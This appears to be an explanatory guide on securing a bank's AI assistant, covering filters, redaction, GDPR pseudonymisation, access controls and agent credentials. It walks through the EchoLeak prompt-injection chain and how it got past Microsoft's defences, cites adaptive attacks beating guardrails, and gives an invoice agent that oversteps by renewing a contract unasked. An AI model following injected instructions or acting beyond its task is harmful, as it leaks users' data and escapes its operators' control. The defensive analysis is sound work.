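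Speed was a poor guide to accuracy in the same test, which used 369 violations and 238 harmless items. A general model without training for the task took about 23 milliseconds, caught 84.6% of the violations and flagged 35.7% of the harmless items. The developers' own filter took about 22 milliseconds, caught 98.4% and flagged one harmless item, or 0.42%. However, one false alarm in 238 items is weak evidence that the true rate is that low, because a filter with a true false positive rate of 2% would do at least that well about 5% of the time. Over a million harmless requests, a rate of 2% instead of 0.42% would mean nearly 16,000 more false alarms.

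Performance can also drop in languages that are rare in training data. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, flagged 6% of English prompts asking for misinformation, 2% of Nepali ones and none of the Igbo ones. These differences are small compared with the 94% of prompts it missed in English. It probably missed so many because it was not built to recognise misinformation.

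A similar gap appears in *Lost in Localization* (2025), which introduces RabakBench, a multilingual test with human-checked items. Llama Guard 3 scored 66.6 out of 100 on self-harm, 59.5 on violence and zero on insults, a difference that an average would hide. A bank with Welsh- or Urdu-speaking customers needs results for those languages and for the kinds of content it wants to block.

### Attackers who adapt

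Most of these comparisons use fixed test sets, which are collections of attacks assembled before testing. These sets are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but they overstate how well a filter will do against a determined person. For example, a developer may report that a filter detects 95% of the attacks in such a set. An attacker who finds one wording among the missed 5% can reuse it, and the detection rate for that attacker's messages is then close to zero.

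Developers train filters on published attacks, and the test sets draw on the same publications, so a high score may mean only that the filter recognises old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, four of them filters. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testers can never prove a defence secure, only try hard to break it and fail.

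They still recommend filters as a useful but limited defence, because filters are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Their study tested whether attackers with ample computing power could break each defence, but it didn't measure how much work that took, which matters to operators. Anthropic's campaigns give some idea of the work. The one high-risk vulnerability in its final 2026 system took 30 hours to find, even though Anthropic had supplied sample questions and the marking criteria.

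Developers who rely on filters argue mainly that a filter that takes days to defeat will deter many attackers and give the operator time to notice the rest. Anthropic recorded thousands of failed attempts during the five days before anyone passed all eight levels of its public test. The company says that in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and update the filter when it found a weakness.

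A case from 2026 shows how quickly a developer can make such an update and what drawbacks it can have. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon found a way past its cybersecurity filter, and on June 12, after learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on the model. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. By June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases, and it restored access the next day. Anthropic maintains that the method had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure comes from testing one known method, so it gives little indication of how well the classifier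 will block new ones.

Anthropic sets its filter to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only low-risk material. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, the filter diverted almost every biology question, including questions about symptoms and lab results, to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the constitution with more detailed exceptions, retrained the classifier and reduced these diversions by about 85% in testing. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable model.

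This kind of over-blocking can drive customers away. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, saying his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. Operators can reduce the harm by sending doubtful requests to a safer model, as Anthropic does, instead of refusing them. They can also exempt people with a legitimate need. Anthropic manually vets some organisations and gives them access without the weapons classifiers.

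Filter updates also need to be prioritized, because most reported jailbreaks are minor. Anthropic has proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for rating the severity of jailbreaks that affect cybersecurity. The score depends on how much the attacker gains, how many tasks the method works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easily others could discover it. A method that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools scores 0, even if it gets past the filter in a clever way.

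### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose the bank has two filters, each of which misses 10% of attacks, and blocks a message if either one flags it. An attack gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, the second filter misses 10% of the attacks that the first one missed, which leaves 1% of the total. If both fail on exactly the same messages, the second filter adds nothing and 10% still get through. Between these cases,

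share missed by both = 0.1 × 0.1 + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the filters' errors, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. Even a moderate correlation of 0.3 raises the share from 1% to 3.7%.

To learn this, the bank has to run both filters on the same attacks and count how many get past both, because two separate detection rates aren't enough. Sharma and colleagues did this with a sample of prompts from their first campaign. The attack success rate was about 14% with safety training alone, 2% with the prompt classifier added and 0.5% with the answer classifier as well. The answer classifier stopped three-quarters of the attacks that the prompt classifier had missed. That is a substantial gain, and it makes sense that the classifiers' errors differed, because they read different text.

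Two filters are more likely to fail on the same inputs if they were trained on similar data and check the same text. An adaptive attacker makes these shared failures even more likely by keeping only the inputs that pass both filters. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked when they combined several guardrails. The bank's rule about email addresses avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

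Adding a second filter also increases false alarms. If each filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests and the errors are independent, the pair blocks 1 − 0.995², or just under 1%, of them. For the bank's million requests, that means wrongly blocking nearly 10,000 customers' messages instead of about 5,000. The bank could block a message only when both filters flag it, which would almost eliminate false alarms but miss many more attacks.

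| Rule | Filters' errors | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block if either filter flags | Independent | 1% | About 1% |
| Block only if both filters flag | Independent | 19% | 0.0025% |
| Either of these rules | Identical | 10% | 0.5% |

A cascade follows the second rule, so its first stage needs a low threshold. If that stage misses 1% of attacks instead of 10%, the whole cascade misses about 11% instead of 19%.

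Combining the scores can work better than combining the verdicts, because a strong warning from one filter can then outweigh mild doubt from the other. For conversations that reach the second stage, Cunningham and colleagues calculate

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score,

and apply a single threshold to the result. They compared several combinations on about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, setting each to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats so that no combination could gain by blocking more. The probe and a small external classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone. Two external classifiers together gained much less, and their scores were also more closely correlated.

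## How is sensitive content found and redacted?

Redaction software finds each sensitive value in a message and chooses what to replace it with. Some designs also restore the original later. Most of these values are personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, or secrets such as passwords and access keys.

### Where redaction can act

The bank's assistant handles the same data in several places, and redaction in one of them does little for the others.

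If the bank rents its model, redacting a message before it leaves the bank keeps the card number away from the supplier and out of the supplier's logs, which no later step can do.

Retrieved records usually hold more personal data than the customer's message. The record of a £35 charge may come with an address, a date of birth and notes that staff typed about a relative. Data the bank removes at this point never enters the model's input, so a prompt injection cannot extract it. When data is stored in separate database fields, not fetching the unnecessary fields is simpler than redacting them. Free text needs redaction because it isn't divided into fields that the bank can leave out.

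Checking the answer is the last chance to stop a disclosure. OWASP calls this "sensitive output handling" and recommends scanning answers for names, phone numbers, identifiers, passwords and tokens. The system should mask or block matches when it is confident enough, and log doubtful ones with an alert. OWASP also suggests a recitation check, which compares long strings in the answer with an index of the training data but misses short or paraphrased passages. Telling the model in the system prompt to keep data secret does not replace checking the answer. Pattern matching can also miss sensitive data if an attacker asks for it in base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A pattern for card numbers, for example, won't match the encoded version. According to OWASP, no ISO/IEC standard covers this control yet, but ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27091* describes a draft standard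 on AI privacy that lists input and output filtering among its measures.

Logs collect copies of sensitive content, and more people may have access to them than to the customer database. It is best to redact an entry before writing it to the log, because removing a value from old backups is difficult. Alerts also shouldn't include a card number that the filter has just removed.

Investigators still need to follow what happened, so OWASP allows for logging a tool's parameters in redacted, summarised or hashed form. A hash is a fixed-length code that software computes from a value. The same account number always gives the same code, so an investigator can tell that two sessions involved one account without knowing which. But an ordinary hash protects short numbers badly. There are only 100 million possible eight-digit account numbers, so anyone with a laptop can hash them all and look up the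 match. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a key, as long as the key stays secret.

### Finding the values

Patterns suit values with a fixed format, and some of these also contain a checksum, a built-in test for typing errors. Payment cards use the Luhn check. Take 4111 1111 1111 1111, a number that developers use for testing payment software. Working from the right, the software leaves the last digit alone, doubles the next one, leaves the one after that alone, and so on. If doubling gives a two-digit number, it subtracts 9. Here it doubles the 4 and seven of the 1s, and leaves eight 1s unchanged:

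8 + (7 × 2) + (8 × 1) = 30.

The number passes because 30 is divisible by 10. For any first fifteen digits, exactly one of the ten possible last digits makes the sum divisible by 10, so one random number in ten passes. If customers' messages contained 1,000 sixteen-digit parcel numbers, the check would rule out about 900 and wrongly flag about 100 as card numbers. International bank account numbers have a stricter test, based on division by 97, which only about one random string in 97 passes.

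A checksum can also cause a filter to miss a card number. A number with one wrong digit always fails the Luhn check, so if a customer mistypes a digit, the filter leaves the whole number in the text, including the fifteen correct digits.

A detector can use nearby words to raise its score for a number that follows "card" or "Visa", even when the checksum fails, and to lower it for one that follows "parcel". Context matters even more for dates, since a date of birth looks like any other date. *SurrogateShield* (2026) tested Presidio, Microsoft's open-source redaction toolkit, on chat queries. Presidio's rule flagged every date as a date of birth, so only 50.78% of those flags were correct.

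Names have no fixed format. Named-entity recognition uses a model trained on labelled text to give each word a label such as person, place or neither, based partly on the words on both sides. In "Ms Shah moved to Reading", the word "to" and the capital letter suggest that "Reading" is a town. The model also marks which word begins a name and which words continue it, so that the software removes "Aoife O'Brien" as one name.

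The bank also has a list of the values it wants to protect, which most organisations that publish redaction tools do not. It can compare every eight-digit number in an answer with its own account numbers, using keyed hashes so that the filter does not need a readable copy of the list. A match to any account except the customer's own is strong evidence of a leak. This method finds only values on the list, and only if they are written in a format the software supports.

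Language models can find sensitive content that follows no fixed format and appears on no list. For example, "I've been off work since the chemo" reveals a medical condition without any identifier. The operator describes the types of data to find, and the model returns the matching phrases. Ordinary software then has to locate each phrase in the original text, because the positions language models give are unreliable.

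The bank can also put a random string, often called a canary, in the system prompt or in a fictitious customer record. Nobody has a legitimate reason to receive the string, so if it appears in an answer, something has almost certainly leaked. But a canary reveals only leaks that include it word for word, so an answer that paraphrases the system prompt will not trigger it.

### Replacing them

Suppose a customer writes, "Priya Shah sent Tom Reid £200, but Tom never got it."

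| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Masking | XXXX sent XXXX £200, but XXXX never got it. |
| Deletion | sent £200, but never got it. |
| Consistent placeholders | [PERSON_1] sent [PERSON_2] £200, but [PERSON_2] never got it. |
| Realistic substitutes | Anna Cole sent Mark Webb £200, but Mark never got it. |

Masking and deletion are the safest options, but in this example they prevent the model from identifying who is missing the money. Consistent placeholders avoid this problem, though the software must recognize that "Tom" and "Tom Reid" are the same person. A mistake can give two people the same placeholder or give one person two.

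Placeholders and substitutes become reversible tokens if the bank keeps a table of what each one stands for. The table should be kept in a separate store that neither the model nor most staff can read. Numbering placeholders afresh in each session is safer than giving each customer a permanent one, because anyone with the logs could use a permanent placeholder to piece together a customer's whole history.

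*SurrogateShield* replaces sensitive values with realistic substitutes and restores the originals in the answer. In its developers' own test of 1,124 queries, no labelled value reached the model's supplier and no substitute remained in a displayed answer. That result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.27%. Substitutes read more naturally than placeholders, but it is harder to notice when one has not been restored. A customer who receives an email addressed to "[PERSON_1]" can tell that something went wrong, but may assume that an email beginning "Dear Anna Cole" was meant for someone else.

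### One message from start to finish

A logged-in customer writes: "Hi, it's Priya Shah. Why did you take £35 from card 4111 1111 1111 1111 on 3 March? Please email the reason to priya@example.com."

1. **Detection.** Named-entity recognition finds the name. A pattern finds the email address. The card number matches a pattern, passes the Luhn check and follows the word "card". The software also finds a date and an amount but keeps both, because the assistant needs them to identify the charge.
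2. **Replacement.** The software stores the three originals and sends the model this text: "Hi, it's [PERSON_1]. Why did you take £35 from card [CARD_1] on 3 March? Please email the reason to [EMAIL_1]."
3. **Retrieval.** The model doesn't know who is asking, so the bank's software finds the account through her login. It redacts the record using the same table, and her name becomes [PERSON_1] there too.
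4. **Answer.** The model writes, "Dear [PERSON_1], we charged £35 on 3 March because card [CARD_1] went over its limit," and asks the email tool to send this to [EMAIL_1].
5. **Restoration.** The software puts back the name and the address, but shows the card only as "ending 1111". It then checks the address against the one on her file. This check has to come after restoration, since there is no way to compare a placeholder with a real address.

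In step 5, the model might write "[Person 1]" or invent a "[PERSON_3]", so the software should hold any answer with a placeholder it did not issue in that session. An injected instruction could also make the model put [CARD_1] into an image address. Restoring the card number there would send it to the attacker, even though the model never saw it. The bank should restore values only in visible text and in approved fields such as the recipient, and never inside links.

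Redacting the input also makes the model's reply easier to check. If the bank has replaced every card number it found, a full card number in the reply is suspicious. Either the detector missed it in the input, or the model memorised it in training or made it up.

### How well the detectors work

*Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) tested several detectors on 100 tidy messages and 560 messy ones with typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation or mixed languages. All the personal data was invented. The table gives the detection rate (recall) for Presidio and for Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that the researchers prompted without further training.

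| Type of data | Presidio, tidy | Presidio, messy | Qwen, tidy | Qwen, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 96.7% | 95.1% | 73.3% | 77.7% |
| Location | 72.5% | 45.7% | 93.8% | 47.1% |
| Email address | 100% | 95.2% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Phone number | 80.0% | 76.3% | 100% | 100% |
| US Social Security number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.2% |
| Card number | 90.0% | 70.0% | 100% | 54.3% |
| Precision, all types | 75.5% | 74.4% | 92.5% | 92.0% |

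Pattern matching still finds most fixed-format data in messy text, while detection of places suffers most. The test probably exaggerates the drop for places somewhat, because it used made-up towns such as "Kellieborough" that no model had seen in training. Qwen's score for card numbers also understates how well it would work for redaction. It labelled nearly half of them as Social Security numbers, which counts as a miss, but an operator who redacts both types would still have removed them. But Qwen also returned unreadable output for 14 of the messy messages, so the software could redact nothing in them.

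The test counts a value as found if the detector marks any part of it under the right type, so a detector that marks twelve digits of a card number and leaves the last four gets full credit. Zafar and Nowaczyk acknowledge that their figures are therefore an upper bound on how well redaction would work. The matching rule can greatly change the score. In *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a test in 25 languages, OpenAI's Privacy Filter had an F1 of 51 out of 100 when any overlap counted and 17 when the boundaries had to match exactly.

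*REDACT* covers 51 types of data and separates out the most sensitive, such as health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth. Presidio detected 7% of these highly sensitive items, the open model GLiNER 42%, Privacy Filter 57%, GPT-4.1 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 77%. These figures are less certain than the others because human annotators often disagreed about which items were highly sensitive. Presidio's result is unsurprising, since nobody can write a pattern for religion. Vats and colleagues caution that much of Privacy Filter's score comes from broad labels for account and ID numbers, and that it also detects religion poorly. Presidio found only 2% of partial mentions, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number, compared with 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both large language models are now old, so current ones may well do better.

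Invented test data can also mislead. *PIIBench* (2026) merges many existing test sets. Presidio had the best F1 of the tools compared on it, at just under 14 out of 100, but found none of the 23 card numbers. In Zafar and Nowaczyk's tidy messages, it found 90% of the card numbers. The difference may be because some test sets contain random digits, most of which fail the Luhn check, so Presidio would be right to reject them.

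Training a detection tool on the kind of text it will process can make it much more accurate. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026) compared tools on clinical notes. BERT, a small model by current standards, had a precision and detection rate of 99% after training for the task, and processed about 2,000 words a second. Presidio was more than twice as fast, but had a precision of 61% and a detection rate of 91%. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters had a precision of 80% and a detection rate of 97%, but processed only 8 words a second, which is too slow for a live chat.

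These results favour combining patterns for anything with a fixed format, a trained model for names and places, and a large language model for the few texts that justify the delay. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes such a pipeline. Its fixed rules alone gave an F1 of 100 for email addresses and 95.5 for bank cards, whichever model handled the remaining types. Zafar and Nowaczyk also propose retraining the model on items it missed in use, then testing it on every type of data, because a model that learns new types can forget old ones.

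An operator should compare products' detection rates at the same false positive rate. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026), for example, compares detection rates at a false positive rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

Even a high detection rate leaves many texts exposed, because a text often contains several sensitive values. If a detector finds 95% of values and its misses are independent, it will find all five values in a five-value message about 77% of the time. The records in *REDACT* average 24 values each, and the same detector would find every value in fewer than 30% of records with that many.

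### What the remaining text gives away

Even if a system finds and redacts every name and number in a text, the remaining details can together identify someone. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, illustrates this in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) with a street where many people are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person in a suit is walking a dog. Similarly, a customer who mentions her village, her job at the only veterinary practice there and last month's flood can be identified without her name.

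Using such clues once took a patient investigator, but language models have made it much easier. In December 2025 Anthropic published redacted interviews with professionals about their use of AI. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) showed that AI agents could re-identify some of the participants. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) then described an automated pipeline for the task. According to *AgentDoxx* (2026), the pipeline identified 9 of 33 scientists from the same collection and unmasked Hacker News and Reddit users with high precision. Scientists are probably easier to identify than most bank customers, because they describe work that they also publish. These studies show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed on the bank's complaints about card fees.

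*AgentDoxx* also mentions work by Ko and colleagues in which models inferred someone's identity during an ordinary analysis task without being asked. An agent with web search could therefore undo the bank's redaction by accident.

Removing more content makes the text less useful. If the software had also removed "£35" and "3 March" from Priya Shah's message, the assistant could not have found the charge. False alarms have the same effect but protect no one. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) tested Privacy Filter on legal and medical texts and measured a detection rate of 64% to 67% and a precision of 25% to 27%. For every ten sensitive passages, Privacy Filter would remove six or seven, along with 17 to 20 passages that the test counted as harmless.

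The true precision may be higher. *GLiNER Guard* does not report precision on SPY, a public test set of legal and medical texts, because SPY labels only personal data about the author. Correctly removing a witness's name would therefore count as a false alarm. If the texts in *GLiNER2-PII* are labeled similarly, some of those 17 to 20 passages were in fact personal data.

One compromise is to make details less precise, for example by changing "3 March" to "early March" in a log while leaving the live conversation unchanged. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) goes further by using a language model to rewrite text so that agents can't trace it to a person. Rewriting suits research or training material better than a complaint the bank has to answer, since the complaint's exact wording may matter.

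### Pseudonymised text under EU law

Suppose the bank also has customers in Ireland, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. Under the regulation, the treatment of Priya Shah's message is pseudonymisation. The definition, quoted in ICTRecht's *Pseudonymisation*, covers processing after which nobody can attribute the data to a specific person without additional information, which the organisation must keep separately and protect. Here, that information is the table that links [PERSON_1] to Priya Shah.

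Anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, but pseudonymised data generally does not. According to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025), the EDPB's 2025 guidelines on pseudonymisation treat data as personal if someone could use additional information to link it to an individual. The bank holds the table, so the redacted message is still personal data for the bank.

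In EDPS v SRB, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the case of someone who receives the text without the table. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte under pseudonyms. Several people complained that nobody had told them about this, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them. The General Court annulled the EDPS's decision, but in September 2025 the Court of Justice set aside the General Court's ruling and sent the case back.

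The court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), reports three findings that matter for redaction:

- A personal opinion relates to the person who holds it, without any further analysis of its content or purpose. A customer's complaint therefore relates to her even with every name removed.
- Pseudonymised data is not automatically personal data for everyone. If the recipient really cannot identify the people concerned, it may not be personal data for that recipient.
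- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the position of the organisation collecting it, at the time of collection. The SRB could identify the authors, so it had to tell them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

The case arose under the data protection rules for EU institutions, but these define personal data and pseudonymisation in the same terms as the GDPR. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* explains that the ruling therefore matters for private companies too.

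The EDPB's anonymisation guidelines, adopted for public consultation in July 2026, largely prevent a bank that sends redacted text to a model supplier from relying on the second finding. Under them, when a company processes data on another's behalf, regulators should judge identifiability from the position of the organisation that decides why and how to process it. In the EDPB's example, a retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis, and the records are personal data for both. A supplier that runs the model on the bank's instructions is in the same position as the agency. If an independent research institute receives redacted records and sets its own purposes, identifiability depends on whether the institute itself can identify people.

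For such a recipient, the likelihood of identification must be insignificant but need not be zero. The EDPB counts any means that someone is reasonably likely to use, including a web search or hiring a specialist, and expects organisations to consider foreseeable technology. The experiments with AI agents are therefore directly relevant to the legal test. A contract that forbids re-identification does not count as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical measures. The EDPB also recommends repeating the assessment periodically, because identification tends to get easier over time. It warns organisations not to describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable, which would rule out those labels for the bank's redacted logs.

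Some of this may change. The pseudonymisation guidelines were still a consultation version in February 2026, when Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* described the EDPB's continuing work on them after the ruling. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states rejected this in October 2026 and want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. Negotiations on the final text could not begin until the European Parliament had agreed on its own position.

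## How do access controls and rate limits restrict what users and models can reach?

Filters and redaction depend on recognising particular content in a text. Access controls depend on who is making a request and what the task requires, so rewording the request does not get past them. Rate limits restrict how often anyone can make requests.

### Authentication to the model

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation decides what that person or program may do. A bank customer might log in with a password and a code from her phone. A program usually presents an API key, a long secret string. Anyone who copies the key can use the model as if they were the key's owner. For this reason, RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a list of controls from the US research organisation, includes encryption and access controls for keys and other credentials.

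OWASP recommends checking access at several layers, including the gateway, the application and the model itself. If only a bank's chat page checked the login, someone who found the address of the model's server could query it directly. OWASP also recommends giving each group of users access only to the models they need. The bank's customers, for example, don't need to query its fraud-detection model. If only the payment system can reach that model, a fraudster has to make real payments to learn which ones it doesn't flag.

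Authentication also links each request to an account, which rate limits and monitoring rely on. But an attacker may be a genuine customer or may have stolen a customer's login. Authentication also doesn't stop a malicious payment reference, because the person who writes it never logs in to the assistant.

### Document permissions at retrieval

The bank's software can query customer records using the account number from the login session, so a customer who types someone else's account number into the chat gets nothing from that account.

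Controlling access to documents takes more work. Suppose the bank's staff have an assistant that searches internal documents. Software splits each document into passages and stores them in an index, along with a list of the people or groups who may read the original. When an employee asks a question, the software looks up her groups, such as "mortgages" or "all staff", and searches only the passages open to them, so the model never receives the others.

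Checking a user's permissions only after the search works less well than limiting the search to documents the user is allowed to read. If the software retrieves the ten best-matching passages and then removes eight that the user isn't allowed to read, the model gets only two, although the index may hold many more that would have helped. Checking only the finished answer is worse still, because a summary can mix open and confidential documents, and its sentences don't show where each fact came from.

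The permissions in the index are copies, so they go out of date. If the index updates every night, an employee who leaves the mortgage team at nine in the morning can still search the team's files all day. Checking permissions in the original system at each request closes this gap but takes longer. Saved answers also need a permission check, because an answer written for a manager may contain facts that a cashier asking the same question should not see.

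Retrieval also reproduces any mistakes in the permissions. For example, a salary spreadsheet that every employee can open but few know about becomes easy to find once an assistant searches every file an employee can open.

### Why a system prompt cannot enforce a permission

The bank could write "Discuss only the logged-in customer's accounts" in the system prompt. This makes a disclosure less likely, but other text that reaches the model can override the instruction, as happened with the email assistant that Zverev and colleagues tested. Text in the prompt can't change a permission check in ordinary code, which compares two values, such as the account numbers in the session and the request, and rejects the request if they differ.

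OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states, "Instructions alone are a weak defense." In its example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and a file in the project tells the agent to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. Rules in the code repository should block both changes. The agent's own permissions should let it propose a fix but not merge it into the product. These controls limit the damage to what the agent may still do, which is waste time or propose something harmful.

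### Least privilege for tools

Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task needs. A connection to one service often exposes many actions, and OpenAI points out that searching support tickets, changing records, sending messages to outsiders and administering the service carry very different risks. The bank's assistant needs to read charges, but not to issue refunds or change a customer's address.

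Narrow tools are easier to secure than broad ones with many checks. In the earlier example, the bank let the model name a recipient and then compared the address with the one on file. It could instead remove the recipient field. The model would then supply only the subject and body, and the bank's software would fill in the address, so the model couldn't send the message to a stranger.

Tools also need reviewing in combination, because a model that can both read private data and send messages can leak that data, even though each ability is ordinary on its own. An update may also give a read-only connector the ability to write, and OpenAI recommends keeping new actions switched off until the person responsible has reviewed them.

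An agent can stay within every limit and still take a wrong action. OpenAI describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may be permitted, but nobody asked the agent to sign a contract. The operator therefore has to define permissions for the task as well as the tool, and require separate approval for new commitments.

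Operators can test such limits without devising an attack that fools the model. One evaluation in *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserts the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model had already been fooled, and checks whether the surrounding software stops it. The tasks come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted prompt injections.

Restrictions on tools also seem to hold up better than most filters when attackers adapt. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with a program that kept rewriting its injections and learned only whether each one had worked. On an agent using the older model GPT-4o-mini, five defences had stopped almost all of the benchmark's fixed attacks. The rewritten attacks got past all of these except Progent, which applies programmable rules to an agent's tool calls. The attacking program had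 a small budget, so a more determined attacker might do better.

### Credentials for agents

When an agent contacts another system, that system must identify who is making the request. The easiest arrangement is to give the agent one permanent key to every customer's records, but a single successful prompt injection could then expose any of them.

OpenAI recommends issuing credentials for each task instead. In the bank, this would work as follows:

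1. Priya Shah asks about a charge. The system creates a task credential that names her, the agent and the purpose.
2. A separate service exchanges this for a narrower credential, which might allow the agent to read her charges for five minutes and do nothing else.
3. The records system checks the credential on every request and logs both the agent and the customer.

Software outside the model should hold the credentials an agent uses. If they never enter the prompt, an injected instruction cannot make the model reveal them. The agent also needs its own identity, so that the log shows whether a user made a change or the agent made it for them.

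When one agent passes work to another, OWASP recommends that every later request carry a verifiable reference to the agent that delegated the work and to the person who started it. Otherwise the records system can identify only the agent that contacted it last. OWASP also warns against assuming that agent A should trust agent C just because A trusts B and B trusts C.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage if one is stolen, but there must still be a way to cancel them. OpenAI notes that stopping an agent may leave a credential valid in another system, and that cancelling a credential does not stop work already under way. The bank's staff therefore need to be able to both stop the agent and cancel its credentials. Older services that accept only permanent keys still lack the protection of short lifetimes.

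None of this stops an authorised agent that an attacker has deceived. Suppose an attacker uses text in a payment reference to trick the assistant into sending out Priya Shah's statement. The request comes from the bank's real agent, during her real session, with a valid credential, so it passes every identity check. OWASP notes that authentication "confirms identity, not intent". The credential still limits the harm, because the agent can misuse only the access it has. If the credential covers only Priya's charges, the agent can't reach another customer's charges.

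### Human approval

When an action that is hard to undo, such as a large payment or a deletion, needs a person's approval, code outside the model has to block it until that person approves. If the model is only instructed to ask first, an attacker can use prompt injection to tell it that the customer has already agreed.

OpenAI advises showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. For example, a customer asked to approve an email should see "Send your March statement to j.cole@example.com?" rather than "Allow the assistant to use email?", which doesn't give her enough information to decide. The software should take these details from the actual tool call, because a manipulated model might describe the action wrongly. If any detail changes after the customer approves, the software should ask again.

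When a person approves an agent's action, the approval covers only the action shown on the screen. OpenAI points out that if an agent has already read sensitive records, approving each outgoing message does not undo that, and the data may leave by another permitted route.

Even cautious people can start to approve actions without checking them when they are tired. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. A second model could check routine actions instead of a person, but OpenAI says such a check should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

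### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes it as the first known case of a prompt injection that could extract data from an AI system in commercial use. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately.

Copilot could read the emails and files that its user could open. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about her work, its search could add this email to the prompt alongside internal material. The instructions led Copilot to put sensitive details into the address of an image in its answer. Her software then requested the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker.

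The document permissions worked correctly. Copilot needed to open only what the employee could open herself, and the attacker never logged in. The weakness was that Copilot combined the attacker's text with her private data while there was a way to send that data out.

The attack got past all three of Microsoft's protections. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the email read like an ordinary business request. A filter removed outside links from answers, but it missed some ways of writing them. A content security policy limited where images could come from, but it allowed a Microsoft service that fetched content from other sites on request. The bank should check its list of approved image sources for any server that does the same.

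Microsoft deployed the fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from external content. Organisations can also reportedly keep external messages out of Copilot in some contexts, though it may then miss relevant information. These changes close the route that the researchers used, but the model may still follow instructions in an email.

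*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. The paper also describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when users connected it to Gmail. The data left from the provider's servers, not the user's browser, so a browser policy would not have blocked it, and a company monitoring its own computers might have seen nothing. The provider fixed ShadowLeak in August 2025.

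### The Agents Rule of Two

Some designs assume that injections will succeed and limit what they can achieve. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simple one. In any one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

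Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three must not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until research makes it possible to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

The rule extends Willison's three conditions for data theft. His list covers sending data out, and property C adds changing things, so the rule also applies to an injection that deletes records without stealing any. Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* cites a similar principle from other researchers that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

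The bank's assistant has all three properties, and the bank can restrict any one of them.

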